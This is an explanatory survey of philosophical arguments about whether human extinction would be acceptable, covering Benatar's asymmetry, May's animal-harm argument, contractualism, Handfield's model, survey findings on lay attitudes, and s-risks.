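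Finneron-Burns holds that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. The argument draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. Even if it may make no difference to the cosmos who writes the symphonies, we might care that humans do. Similarly, a family may be sad that it is dying out even if equally pleasant people will move into its house. This explains why replacement would be a loss, but it doesn't show that the successors add nothing, since most families would still prefer pleasant new occupants to an empty house.

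Finneron-Burns takes the same view of uploads as of other machines. Bostrom describes a successful upload as keeping the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness. Philosophers disagree about whether the upload would be the same person. If it would, everyone alive today could upload themselves and survive the extinction of humanity. Losing their bodies might matter a great deal to them, but uploading would be very different from everyone dying and machines taking their place.

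When someone says that human extinction would be fine, what they mean depends on what they expect to come afterwards. A person who would be happy with any kind of successor, but horrified by an empty planet, would not be fine with an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

### Does an existential threat imply a right to survive?

In security studies, the thing whose survival is at stake is called the "referent object". The term is central to *Security* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, which treats security as a particular kind of politics. In their theory, an issue becomes a security issue when someone, often a government, successfully presents it as a threat to the existence of something and calls for emergency measures. *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* quotes the book's definition, under which people must see a referent object as existentially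 threatened and it must have "a legitimate claim to survival".

Maxwell called well-informed North Koreans an existential threat to the regime without suggesting that the regime had a legitimate claim to survive. This usage counts against the second condition, under which someone who accepts extinction should reject the phrase "existential threat to humanity" because it would imply that humanity has such a claim.

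The theory helps to explain why. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde say that presenting something as an existential threat is only a "move", which creates a security issue only if an audience accepts it. A North Korean official who used Maxwell's words to ask for tighter censorship would be making such a move and would need the audience to agree that the regime should survive. Maxwell was recommending the opposite. So the claim that something should survive seems to be part of the request for protection, and people can use the words "existential threat" without making that request.

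Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, argues that emergency measures are morally permissible only if there is a real existential threat to something and, as a separate requirement, that thing deserves to be defended. A political order deserves defence only if it meets the basic needs of its own people and respects those of outsiders. A regime that starves its people can therefore face a real existential threat and still have no right to use emergency measures against that threat.

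In *Just Initiation of Securitization*, Floyd (2019) holds that human beings pass the second test because they are valuable in themselves, but makes an exception for morally wicked people. Someone who would welcome human extinction for the sake of other animals could ask why humanity as a whole shouldn't have to pass the test for political orders, with animals as the outsiders. Floyd would disagree, because on this theory other species deserve defence only if they contribute to human needs. This dispute is about whether humanity deserves defence, and both sides can still agree that something threatens its existence.

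People at risk may not want protection either. *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* mentions that people in the areas of West Africa affected by the Ebola epidemic in 2014 and 2015 strongly opposed the emergency response meant to protect them. Their opposition didn't make them less likely to catch Ebola, just as accepting extinction doesn't take anyone out of danger.

### Who speaks for humanity?

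Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, criticise the political scientist Nathan Sears's proposal to make humanity a referent object. They are less concerned with whether humanity deserves to survive than with who gets to speak for it. Some who spoke of humanity in the past excluded other people from it as "savages" who belonged to nature. They also argue that treating everyone as a single vulnerable population hides large differences in who creates the dangers and who suffers most from them. Powerful countries could then use emergency measures to pursue their own interests in humanity's name.

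This criticism is strongest against proposals for emergency measures, such as worldwide surveillance, and weaker against the claim that everyone could die. A large enough asteroid would kill everyone, including the people whom earlier writers left out of "humanity", and one can say so without assuming that they all share the same interests. A person might therefore distrust talk of "existential risk to humanity" because they care about human beings and have noticed who usually speaks on the subject. That person doesn't accept extinction, although their distrust could easily be mistaken for acceptance in an argument.

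In practice, it may also be hard to persuade people with appeals on behalf of the whole world. Buzan and Wæver (2009) note in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* that such appeals have found audiences less easily than appeals on behalf of states and similar groups.

### Does anything have to stop existing?

Some people object that "existential" is the wrong word for catastrophes that humanity survives. A permanent world dictatorship, for example, might leave as many people alive as before. Torres notes a similar oddity in Bostrom's use of "terminal", which includes things people can survive, such as a lifetime in prison.

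*Calamity Theory*, a book about the field, has a chapter called *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, which criticises writers on existential risk for ignoring existential philosophy. In that philosophy, "existence" refers to a person's lived experience, including the knowledge that they will die. The criticism is reasonable as a point about the word's history, but the philosophical sense doesn't tell us which catastrophes the term should cover, because someone can have an existential crisis in perfect safety.

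Greaves has some sympathy with the objection that nothing has to stop existing in an existential catastrophe, but points out that the broader idea would still need a definition under a better name. Greaves also suggests that something does stop existing in these cases, namely a flourishing future for humanity, and keeps the usual term for continuity with earlier work.

On its own, the suggestion about a flourishing future would make almost any misfortune existential, because almost any misfortune ends the existence of something if we are free to choose what. When a man loses his job, his career ends, but few people would call his employer an existential threat to him. To call a loss existential, we need some reason to think what was lost was essential to the party at risk.

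People do use "existential" this way. Floyd counts a threat as existential if it endangers either a thing's survival or its "essential character". Theiler describes "societal security" as the survival of a group's culture, language and identity, which the group could lose even if all its members lived. Similarly, a military coup can be an existential threat to a country's democracy but not to the country itself, because only the democracy would end if elections were permanently abolished.

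Whether a permanent dictatorship would be existential for humanity in this sense depends on whether freedom or flourishing is essential to humanity. Finneron-Burns thinks flourishing is. Someone who thinks humanity is just the human species would say that humanity had survived, even if they thought its survival was the worst thing about the dictatorship.

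## What do people accept when they judge human extinction acceptable?

A person who says human extinction would be fine may only mean that an Earth without humans would be no worse than an Earth with them. They probably don't mean that it would be fine for a virus to kill eight billion people. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. People often make a similar distinction about their own deaths. Some dread dying but not being dead, and others the reverse.

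Nearly everyone who writes on the subject agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short. They disagree about Being Extinct, and Torres sorts their positions into three families:

- On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens. Once everyone has gone, the absence of humans adds nothing.
- On further-loss views, Being Extinct is bad as well, because the world would lose something valuable, such as art, science or the happiness of future people.
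- On pro-extinctionist views, Being Extinct would be better than carrying on.

Suppose a catastrophe kills more and more people over the course of a week. People in all three camps can agree that the catastrophe gets worse with every death. The equivalence theorist thinks it stops getting worse once the last person dies. The further-loss theorist thinks it suddenly becomes much worse at that point, and the pro-extinctionist thinks things begin to improve.

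If everyone freely decided not to have children, nobody would die early, and an equivalence theorist would find little to object to. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian who held a further-loss view, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

A pro-extinctionist need not think Being Extinct would be good. Knutsson considers an empty world the best possible one but would not call it good, just as a patient can prefer amputation to gangrene without being glad to lose a leg.

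### How many people accept extinction?

Accepting extinction is a minority view. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people whether it would be good, bad or neither if humans went extinct in the next 100 years. In two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, 69 and 66 per cent said it would be bad. About 7 per cent in each said it would be good, and the rest chose neither. Among 143 people in China, 70 per cent said bad and 9 per cent said good. Roughly three in ten people in each sample declined to call extinction bad, although most participants pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and involved great suffering.

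Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered even a painless one bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. Both reasons fit a further-loss view better than an equivalence view.

To find out how much the further loss matters to people, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors could rebuild.

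Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the non-extinction death toll from 99 to 80 per cent to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, the death of 80 per cent of people, and the death of everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. The researchers counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

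The researchers randomly assigned other participants to different versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it killed nobody but left 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and in a fourth, survivors' descendants would have a future "better than today in every conceivable way". The table shows what percentage of those who gave the ranking above found extinction uniquely bad.

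| Version of the question | UK public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People whose main cause is existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Catastrophe causes infertility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

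Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term unless something draws their attention to it. The infertility version is weaker evidence for this than the others, because its difference from the basic version was not statistically significant in the American sample.

It doesn't follow that most people hold equivalence views. Suppose the death of each 1 per cent of humanity counts as 1 unit of badness, and humanity's absence adds a further loss of L. The difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying is 80, and the difference between 80 and 100 per cent dying is 20 + L. The second difference is larger only if L is more than 60. Someone who thinks humanity's absence is half as bad as the deaths of everyone alive would set L at 50, and so would give the same answer as someone who thinks that absence doesn't matter at all.

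We also learn little from the experiment about people who accept extinction, because the researchers asked the question about differences only of people who ranked no catastrophe first and everyone's death last. In the basic version, 17 per cent of the British participants and 34 per cent of the Oxford students ranked the outcomes some other way. That group would include anyone who thought it better for humanity to end than for a fifth of it to struggle on. Coleman and colleagues did not repeat the ranking, but their results are close to those of Schubert and colleagues, who had earlier found that 78 per cent of 183 Americans thought extinction would be bad when the only other option was "not bad".

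Philosophers have found the questions hard to answer too. In 2021, Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* carried an invitation from Torres to take a survey of about 50 questions, and several readers objected to the wording. One item stated that a world without humanity would, all things considered, be good. A reader pointed out that this could mean that such a world would be good in itself or that it would be better than a world with people. Knutsson would presumably reject the first statement and accept the second. Another reader thought nobody knew enough about the future to say whether the world would be better without us.

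### Benatar's asymmetry

One well-known argument for ending humanity doesn't depend on most lives being miserable. Benatar (2006), in *Better Never to Have Been*, argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, and that it would be better if humanity died out because there were no new people. Benatar's *Every Conceivable Harm*, a later reply to critics, sets out the four claims behind the argument:

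1. It is bad when someone feels pain.
2. It is good when someone feels pleasure.
3. A lack of pain is good, even if nobody exists to benefit from it.
4. A lack of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody.

Suppose a couple decide not to have a daughter. She will never have a toothache or lose a friend, which by the third claim is an advantage of her not existing. She will also never enjoy a summer holiday, but by the fourth claim this is not a disadvantage, because nobody exists to be deprived of it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage, however pleasant her life would have been.

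Benatar supports the asymmetry by arguing that it explains judgments most people already make. We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy. It sounds odd to say you had a child for the child's own sake, but not to say you avoided having one for that reason. Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had the child, but nobody can regret a happy child's absence for the sake of the child who never existed. People are sad about suffering in distant countries, but they don't grieve over the happy people who could have lived on uninhabited islands.

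Roberts (2025) argues in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that if people ought to choose the better outcome, antinatalists like Benatar have to say that choosing extinction is obligatory, even if every future person would be happy and make nobody else worse off.

Benatar also thinks that extinction should come sooner rather than later. Some generation has to be last, and it will suffer whenever it lives, because nobody younger will be there to grow food, run hospitals or bury the dead. Postponing extinction doesn't remove that suffering, and it adds the harm of existence for everyone born in the meantime. The exception is what *Better Never to Have Been* calls phased extinction, in which people have a few more children so that the last generation is much smaller than today's population. Benatar is unsure whether this would reduce the total harm.

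Some critics reject the asymmetry. Bradley, in *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness*, points out that on one standard definition, something is good if and only if it is better than its absence. If pleasure is good in this sense, a life with pleasure has an advantage over no life. Benatar can reject the definition and insist that missing pleasures make things worse only for people who exist.

Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts the asymmetry but denies that it shows that never existing is better. This reply seems more promising. If the couple's daughter would have had eighty happy years and one headache, the judgments about procreation suggest that her happiness wouldn't oblige anyone to create her, but they don't show that it couldn't make up for her headache. If it could, having her wouldn't harm her on balance, and her parents would be free to have her or not. Benatar has to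 say that the headache alone would make her existence a harm to her on balance.

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz offers a principle with this result: people may start a life if and only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar objects that this restates the duty not to create miserable people without explaining it. Benatar may be right, but a person can hold the principle consistently, and it is easier to believe than the claim about the headache.

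Benatar does not infer that anyone should kill people. *Better Never to Have Been* distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction", in which people grow old and nobody replaces them. Killing cuts lives short and usually wrongs the victims. Benatar holds that never existing is better than living but that death is bad, which can seem inconsistent. *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* (Leak, 2026) examines two theories he uses to resist the conclusion that death is better than living on. The first is that death deprives people of the good things in life, and the second is that it annihilates them. The first fits well with Benatar's asymmetry, in which the absence of pleasure is bad when it deprives somebody, because a person who has started to live can be deprived.

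### May's argument from harm to animals

Todd May (2018) tentatively suggests in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?* that the end of humanity would be a tragedy and might also be a good thing. He compares humanity to Oedipus and King Lear, who do wrong and still have the audience's sympathy. Extinction might be good because humans wreck ecosystems through climate change, take over more and more land, and breed millions of animals for lives of misery in factory farms. But humans also bring art, science and a capacity for wonder that few if any other animals have.

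To weigh art and science against the suffering humans cause animals, May asks how many innocent people it would be worth sacrificing to preserve the works of Shakespeare, and answers none. If a bomb were about to go off in the Louvre, few of us would save the paintings before the visitors. So unless animals matter enormously less than people, art and science can't justify the amount of suffering humans cause.

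This leaves out most of what makes human lives worth living. A world without us would lose friendships, jokes and good meals as well as Shakespeare. May does count happiness in *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, a summary of a later book, and thinks that for most people it outweighs unhappiness over a lifetime. But the harm to animals that must be weighed against it is still very large. According to the summary, Americans slaughter about eight billion chickens, 130 million pigs and 32 million cows a year, roughly one animal for every person on Earth.

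Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) makes the obvious response that people could stop destroying the world instead of leaving it. That would preserve art and happiness while ending the worst of the harm. In his 2018 essay, May saw no reason to expect the harmful practices to diminish, but the later summary describes ways to reduce them. These include cutting back factory farming while helping people who rely on cheap meat, and slowing population growth by giving women more education and opportunity. May now uses the question of extinction mainly to make these reforms feel urgent.

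The response shows that extinction isn't the best option, but it doesn't show that extinction would be worse than what people will actually do. A town might prefer a clean factory to no factory, and no factory to the one that is poisoning its river. May's argument for accepting extinction therefore depends on a forecast of how humans will behave, and it would be much weaker if they behaved much better.

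Even on the gloomy forecast, May doesn't suggest that people alive today should die for the sake of animals. Living people have a great deal to lose, whereas people who never exist lose nothing.

### Would anyone be left to mind?

In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that death can harm people by depriving them of benefits they would have enjoyed, whether or not they experience the loss. Handfield therefore rejects the common claim that extinction can't matter because nobody would be around to mind it. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued similarly that death is nothing to us, since we are not there to experience it. If Epicurus were right, it would be hard to explain what is wrong with painlessly killing a hermit asleep in the woods, or to object to a weapon that killed everyone on Earth instantly and without warning.

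Most people who say that nobody would mind human extinction don't want to defend a weapon that kills everyone. They can instead claim that victims of a catastrophe lose the rest of their lives, while people who never exist lose nothing. On this view, which is an equivalence view, it is acceptable for humanity to die out peacefully because people stop having children, but murder is still wrong.

May thinks even this claim misses that people play music and do science because they find these things worthwhile, so it would be a loss to the world if they stopped. One could object that this is only a human point of view, which would vanish with us. May agrees that it is a human point of view, but replies that whether extinction would be a tragedy is also a human question.

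Handfield tests how much such losses could matter when no people remain. Suppose a meteorite is going to kill everyone. The contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence could survive the impact and last a while longer, but only if one person first gets a hard kick in the shins. Handfield finds it extremely difficult to believe that the paintings would be worth the kick. This seems right about objects that nobody is left to see. May, however, is concerned with practices and experiences, and if nobody ever hears music again, more is lost than the written scores.

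### Could anyone reasonably object?

Finneron-Burns argued in 2017 that extinction need not be wrong, using a moral theory called contractualism. According to this theory, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns considers four possible reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from coming into existence.
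- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause psychological trauma, for example among people who knew they were the last.

Only the last two count for a contractualist, because objections have to come from individuals on their own behalf. People who never exist can't object, and civilisation isn't a person. A principle that allowed extinction would therefore be acceptable if it harmed no one against their will.

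Someone can accept this claim about wrongness and still think that extinction would be very sad. If the last speakers of a language raise their children in another one, something valuable may disappear without anybody having done wrong. Finneron-Burns's later view that it would be a loss if other beings replaced humans is therefore compatible with the 2017 argument.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the argument's assumption that merely possible people have no claims. If they did have claims, their missing lives could count against extinction. The difficulty is that there would be an enormous number of claimants, and every couple who stopped at two children would be denying someone's claim.

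But it is also hard to leave possible people out altogether. Suppose a couple know that any child they had would live in agony. A contractualist can say that having the child would be wrong because the child would then exist and could object. But a happy child would also exist if the parents had one, and could be glad of it. Benatar makes this point against Rivka Weinberg, who holds that we have moral obligations only to people who do or will exist. Defenders of that principle must explain why a future person's complaint counts against creating them while a future person's gratitude does not count in favour. Contractualists could answer that morality is about avoiding justified complaints, but people who doubt the asymmetry will ask why morality is only about complaints.

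### When might it be better to stop?

Handfield assumes that it is better for a population to exist if everyone in it has a sufficiently good life, and better for it not to exist if everyone has a sufficiently bad one. These assumptions favour survival, but Handfield still concludes that there will probably come a time when humanity ought to end.

The argument turns on the difference between partial and impartial reasons. A parent has a partial reason to help their own child, which strangers don't share. Handfield thinks that the most powerful reasons to avoid extinction are largely of this kind. People start scientific projects, build institutions and write books in the hope that others will carry on from where they left off, and the last generation would lose that hope. In Handfield's model, the wellbeing of generation i, when there are n generations in total, is

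wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n).

Here pᵢ stands for private goods, which the generation produces and enjoys itself, and sᵢ(n) for shared goods, which depend on what later generations do. A negative total means that the generation's lives are so wretched that it would be impartially better if that generation didn't exist.

A generation's own reasons for having children can conflict with impartial reasons against it. Suppose the present generation gets 20 units of wellbeing from private goods, plus 5 from shared goods if it is the last generation or 15 if one more follows. Having children would raise its wellbeing from 25 to 35. If the children's own wellbeing would be −50, their parents would still have a reason to create them, but an impartial observer would think they should not act on it.

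Handfield expects this conflict to arise if humanity lasts long enough. In about five billion years the Sun will swell and engulf the Earth, which will already have been too hot to live on for millions of years. Moving to other solar systems would only delay the problem, because the universe is running out of usable energy. Climate change and nuclear war don't yet give us the same reason to stop, because there is a fair chance that humanity would outlast them and later generations would flourish.

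Handfield sees no reason to prefer a longer human history if it contains the same number of equally good lives as a shorter one. He compares a population the size of New York's that exists for a short time with one the size of Swindon's that exists for much longer. People who instead value humanity's highest achievements might also have a reason to want humanity to end, if its later achievements would be much weaker. The philosopher Thomas Hurka notes that many people think Muhammad Ali's boxing career would have been better without its last, much weaker fights.

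One of Handfield's reviewers objected that misery gives us a reason to improve future lives, not to end the species. Handfield agrees as long as improvement is possible, but thinks that eventually it won't be. A more worrying problem is how anyone would know that improvement had become impossible. Handfield fears that people would be too attached to their own projects to admit it. They could also make the opposite mistake and give up during a bad century. Nobody could correct that mistake, whereas the children of a generation that wrongly carried on would suffer but could still decide to stop.

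The argument gives people alive now no reason to welcome extinction, so someone could agree with all of it and still hope that humanity lasts another billion years.

### Which endings are acceptable?

The table compares what these arguments allow. Where the writers do not discuss successors, the last column gives what their reasoning seems to imply.

| Position | Someone kills everyone | Everyone chooses not to have children | Successors replace humans |
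|---|---|---|---|
| Benatar | Wrong | Better than continuing, and the sooner the better | No improvement if the successors can suffer |
| May | Not defended, since living people have much to lose | Possibly good, if humans go on harming animals | Depends on how the successors treat animals |
| Finneron-Burns (2017) | Wrong | Not wrong if it harms nobody against their will | Not wrong on the same condition |
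| No one would be left to mind | Acceptable only on the Epicurean version, if instant and painless | Acceptable | Acceptable on the same terms |
| Handfield | Not defended | Better once all future lives would be wretched | Less of a loss if the successors continue human culture |

Few people who want humanity to end defend mass killing. The Gaia Liberation Front, which regards humans as a cancer on the biosphere, is an exception. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement also objects to what humans do to the planet, but its motto is "May we live long and die out" and it rejects any method that would cause suffering or shorten lives. Moya (2021), in *Human extinction*, sets the same condition for philosophical pessimists, who think it is always better not to exist. In Moya's view, they should welcome extinction, "but not yet", because it has to come from a conscious decision, so for now they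 share the goal of preventing catastrophes.

Humanity could end voluntarily without anyone deciding that it should. If couples went on having fewer than two children on average, each for their own reasons, the population would eventually shrink to nothing. Some people in the last generations would probably want humanity to continue, and they would live through an ending they had not chosen, even though nobody had forced them to do anything. On Finneron-Burns's argument, their distress could count as an objection. Benatar would also regret their distress, but would point out that some generation has to go through it.

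Torres counts support for deliberately replacing *Homo sapiens* with successors as a form of pro-extinctionism. Many supporters of replacement say they oppose human extinction, because they count the successors as human. They often care a great deal about how much value the future contains, and may want our species to be replaced for the same reason that other further-loss theorists want it to survive.

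## Can someone who accepts extinction still be concerned about existential risk?

People can be concerned about the end of something without thinking it worth keeping. Suppose a town council plans to close an old cinema. One woman loves the place for its own sake. Her brother finds it shabby and wouldn't miss it, but he worries about the projectionist, who is sixty-one and has never had another job. A local reporter doesn't mind whether it closes, but goes to every meeting because the plan makes a good story.

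The woman's brother can worry without thinking the cinema worth preserving, though she cannot, and the philosophy of emotion helps to explain why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anthony Kenny defined the "formal object" of a state such as an emotion as the characteristic a thing must have if the state is to relate to it. The formal object of fear is danger. Mueller (2021) describes the view that to fear something is to fear it as a danger, just as to be angry with someone is to be angry with her as offensive. For example, a man who says he is afraid of a teaspoon must think it could do some harm.

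A danger is always a danger to something, and *Foundations of Emotion* (Tappolet, 2025) describes emotions as responses to things of concern to the individual. So the brother must care about something that the cinema's closure threatens, but it needn't be the cinema itself. Similarly, someone who fears nuclear war might be afraid for humanity, for their children or for the whales.

Caring about something lasts longer than being frightened by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes emotions that are occurrences, such as panic, from those that are dispositions, such as hostility. Caring seems to be a disposition, and being concerned for something in this sense means valuing it. The woman may not think about the cinema for weeks, but she will be anxious before the vote, relieved if the council postpones it and sad if the cinema closes.

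Caring about people does not require wanting them to continue existing. A daughter can love her dying father and hope that he dies soon. Similarly, someone who thinks human lives contain too much suffering can want things to go well for humans without wanting there to be more of them. Knutsson (2022) says that the most defensible reason for judging extinction less bad than continued existence is concern for those who are or would be really badly off, and distinguishes this judgement from longing for extinction or gloating over it.

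People can fear something they believe is safe, as nervous flyers often do. Similarly, a philosopher who has concluded that extinction would be fine may still dread it. Several other kinds of concern are consistent with that conclusion. Curiosity like a reporter's gives such a person little reason to want extinction prevented, since an astronomer can find an asteroid's orbit fascinating without having any reason to want it to miss Earth.

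### The deaths

Almost everyone who accepts extinction would still object to the deaths a catastrophe would cause. In the 2025 paper on purported risks, Knutsson argues that we should treat extinction through mass death roughly like any other involuntary mass death. On this view, ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because more people die, and the end of the species adds no separate moral concern.

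This is a reason to worry about extinction, but it is also a reason to worry about any other catastrophe that kills many people. Suppose a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people has a one in 1,000 chance of happening this century, and a famine that kills 400 million has a one in 20 chance. The expected number of deaths is 8 million from the first and 20 million from the second. Someone concerned only about the deaths should worry more about the famine, even though it could never end humanity.

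They should also ask how much it costs to prevent a death. Leech's *Existential risk as common cause*, an essay on why people with very different values should want to prevent extinction, suggests that even someone who ignores future generations would probably have to act if the chance of extinction within a lifetime were around 1 per cent. One reader of the essay cited an estimate of $100,000 per life saved by reducing existential risk, compared with $3,500 for a malaria charity. Another cited an estimate for AI risk of between $3 and $1,000 per life in the present generation. The highest of these figures for existential risk is more than 30,000 times the lowest, so it would be rash to rely heavily on any of them.

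### Catastrophes that people survive

Greaves remarks that people who don't think premature extinction is enormously bad are still likely to find a wider notion of existential catastrophe useful. They will probably agree that it includes at least some catastrophes that leave survivors, such as a permanent world dictatorship.

People who accept extinction may not agree about all of these risks. Greaves also mentions extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without making extinction come sooner. Someone who thinks that nobody loses anything by never being born would object to the famines along the way, but not to the smaller population afterwards. Someone who accepts extinction because of factory farming might see some good in a permanent collapse of civilisation. The permanent dictatorship is the example most likely to alarm everybody.

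S-risks, risks of suffering on a scale far beyond all suffering on Earth so far, are at least as alarming as extinction. The Foundational Research Institute's *S-risks* (2017), a talk by a group that works to reduce them, uses Bostrom's grid of risks by scope and severity. Extinction would remove everything valuable from humanity's future. The talk places s-risks beyond extinction on the grid because they would also add things we would want to avoid whatever else happened, and could affect sentient beings throughout the universe.

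The talk takes an example from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a man named Matt has to persuade Greta, an uploaded human mind, to run her owner's smart home. When she refuses, he speeds up time for her so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Suffering like Greta's would become an s-risk if an enormous number of uploads endured it. Matt torments Greta to make her obey, not out of sadism. The talk argues that suffering on a vast scale could similarly come about without anyone wanting it, through conflict or because people had created machines that could suffer but couldn't tell them so.

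Whether every s-risk is also an existential risk depends on what humanity's potential is. One example in the talk is a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could say that humanity had fulfilled its potential and that the astronomical suffering was therefore not an existential catastrophe. A person who accepts extinction because suffering matters most to them would find this absurd.

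People who worry about s-risks don't have to worry about extinction, and may even see it as a solution, since extinct humans can't spread suffering to other planets. *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* includes s-risks among its arguments. Preventing s-risks and preventing extinction can also call for different work. As the Foundational Research Institute points out in its talk, disaster shelters might save humanity without making its future any better. A device that shut down a superintelligent machine after 1,000 years would do little to prevent extinction, but it would prevent suffering from continuing beyond that point.

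Most wars and pandemics that could end humanity are more likely to leave survivors. If the survivors rebuilt, they might do so with harsher governments and less trust between countries, which could make an s-risk more likely. So even someone who would prefer extinction to a future full of suffering has a reason to want peace.

### Does saving humanity put anyone at risk?

Knutsson argues that the worry about suffering limits what people should do to prevent extinction. He starts from the idea that exposing others to risk is morally objectionable to some extent even if nothing goes wrong, as when someone stores explosives unsafely. It is worse if the possible harm is severe, or if the people exposed to it haven't consented and somebody else gets the benefit. Such a risk is especially hard to justify for the sake of a "pure benefit", one that doesn't reduce anything bad. For example, we may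 drive a little less cautiously than usual, slightly endangering pedestrians, to get a badly injured passenger to hospital, but not to make a passenger's pleasure more intense.

Knutsson thinks that trying to secure humanity's survival so that many happy people will exist is more like the second journey. Future people can't consent, and they may be capable of worse suffering than anyone alive today. The people who suffered would also not be the ones who stood to gain, because a terrible future and a wonderful one would contain different individuals. Knutsson concludes that people should generally prevent extinction only in ways that also reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, or at least don't increase it. Avoiding great wars meets this condition, but a programme to fill other planets with people would be much less likely to do so.

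The condition seems too strict for some emergencies. If astronomers deflected an asteroid that would otherwise kill everyone next year, they would make later suffering possible by keeping humanity going. But they would also save eight billion people from being killed, which is not a pure benefit. The drive to the hospital shows that Knutsson accepts some extra risk to prevent a grave harm. A surgeon who saves a child's life is in a similar position. Knutsson notes that saving someone who will help create new beings enables the harm those beings will face, but few people would want the surgeon to stop. Knutsson's "generally" presumably allows for such cases. The argument is more convincing against projects whose main purpose is to make the future larger.

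### People who want humanity to continue

Someone who sees no value in humanity's survival can still care that most other people do. Similarly, an atheist may think a village shrine is just a pile of stones and still oppose a plan to bulldoze it, because the villagers treasure it and nobody has asked them.

This reason for concern applies even if no one dies early. Imagine that a terrorist releases a virus that makes everybody infertile but has no other symptoms. The last generation might live in reasonable comfort, but billions of people who wanted children, or wanted humanity to go on, would have had that choice taken from them. Knutsson cites Hansson's idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, though other considerations can override it. Knutsson's own argument doesn't rely on rights, and someone who accepts extinction can share this concern without doing so either,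 as long as they think other people's wishes matter.

Respect for those wishes gives a clearer reason to oppose the terrorist than to stop an asteroid, since only the terrorist can fail to respect them. Still, the villagers would presumably want help if a flood threatened the shrine, and a considerate atheist might carry a few sandbags. But it would be too much to expect couples to have children they don't want because other people want humanity to continue.

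But future people can't consent to being born. Knutsson sees something selfish in a group prolonging its own existence when this increases the risk of harm to future beings. Someone who agrees may give less weight to what living people want, but could still object to secretly sterilising them.

### Needing humans for something else

Someone might see no worth in humanity itself and still need it for something else they value. Leech's essay begins with a person for whom only art makes life worth living. They could raise money for artists, but they also have a reason to prevent extinction, because nobody can enjoy art if everyone is dead. The same reasoning works for many other values. Leech borrows a list of more than a hundred from Caspar Oesterheld, including abundance, wisdom, punctuality, envy and crime.

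So far this shows only that preventing extinction would help. To show that it should come before promoting art directly, Leech needs extinction to be fairly likely fairly soon and needs people to be able to do something about it. The argument also assumes a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, who gives reasonable weight to future lives. Leech lists the people it doesn't reach:

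- people who are well over 99 per cent sure that nothing can affect whether extinction happens;
- egoists, and "parochialists", who think their responsibility to those close to them outweighs any responsibility to distant strangers;
- nihilists, who think there are no moral properties;
- people who honour a value instead of promoting it, for example by always telling the truth instead of trying to increase the amount of honesty in the world;
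- people who think that life is bad in itself, or that humans do more harm than good;
- people who think that preventing s-risks matters more;
- people who reject the use of probabilities or expected value in moral decisions;
- "satisficers", who think that having some of a good thing is vital but that more of it has no moral significance.

Many of these people don't accept extinction. A parochialist, for example, may love humanity but be busy caring for a sick aunt. Some of those who do accept it have more reason for concern than the list suggests. Leech points out that a deep ecologist who hoped for human extinction would need a very narrow catastrophe, one that ended all human life but not all life, and would have to work against anything worse. They would therefore have reason to worry about a large enough asteroid, but not about a disease that infects only humans.

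One reader suggested another reason for deep ecologists to want humanity to survive. In 500 million to a billion years, the brightening Sun will make the Earth too hot for most plants and animals, and humans could delay this by putting reflective material between the Earth and the Sun. Leech doubted that this would persuade many deep ecologists, since they seem to value whatever would happen without us. If so, they would presumably accept the loss of those plants and animals.

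Opposing birth doesn't require accepting extinction either. Torres (2020), in *Can anti-natalists oppose human extinction?*, describes "no-extinction anti-natalism", which values humanity's survival but opposes having children. The two are compatible if technology allows a final generation to live indefinitely. Torres considers whether people may keep having children until that technology arrives. If they may not, it has to arrive within the lifetime of people already born. Personal identity also raises problems. For instance, if uploading a mind created a new person instead of prolonging an existing person's life, it would be hard to distinguish from having a child.

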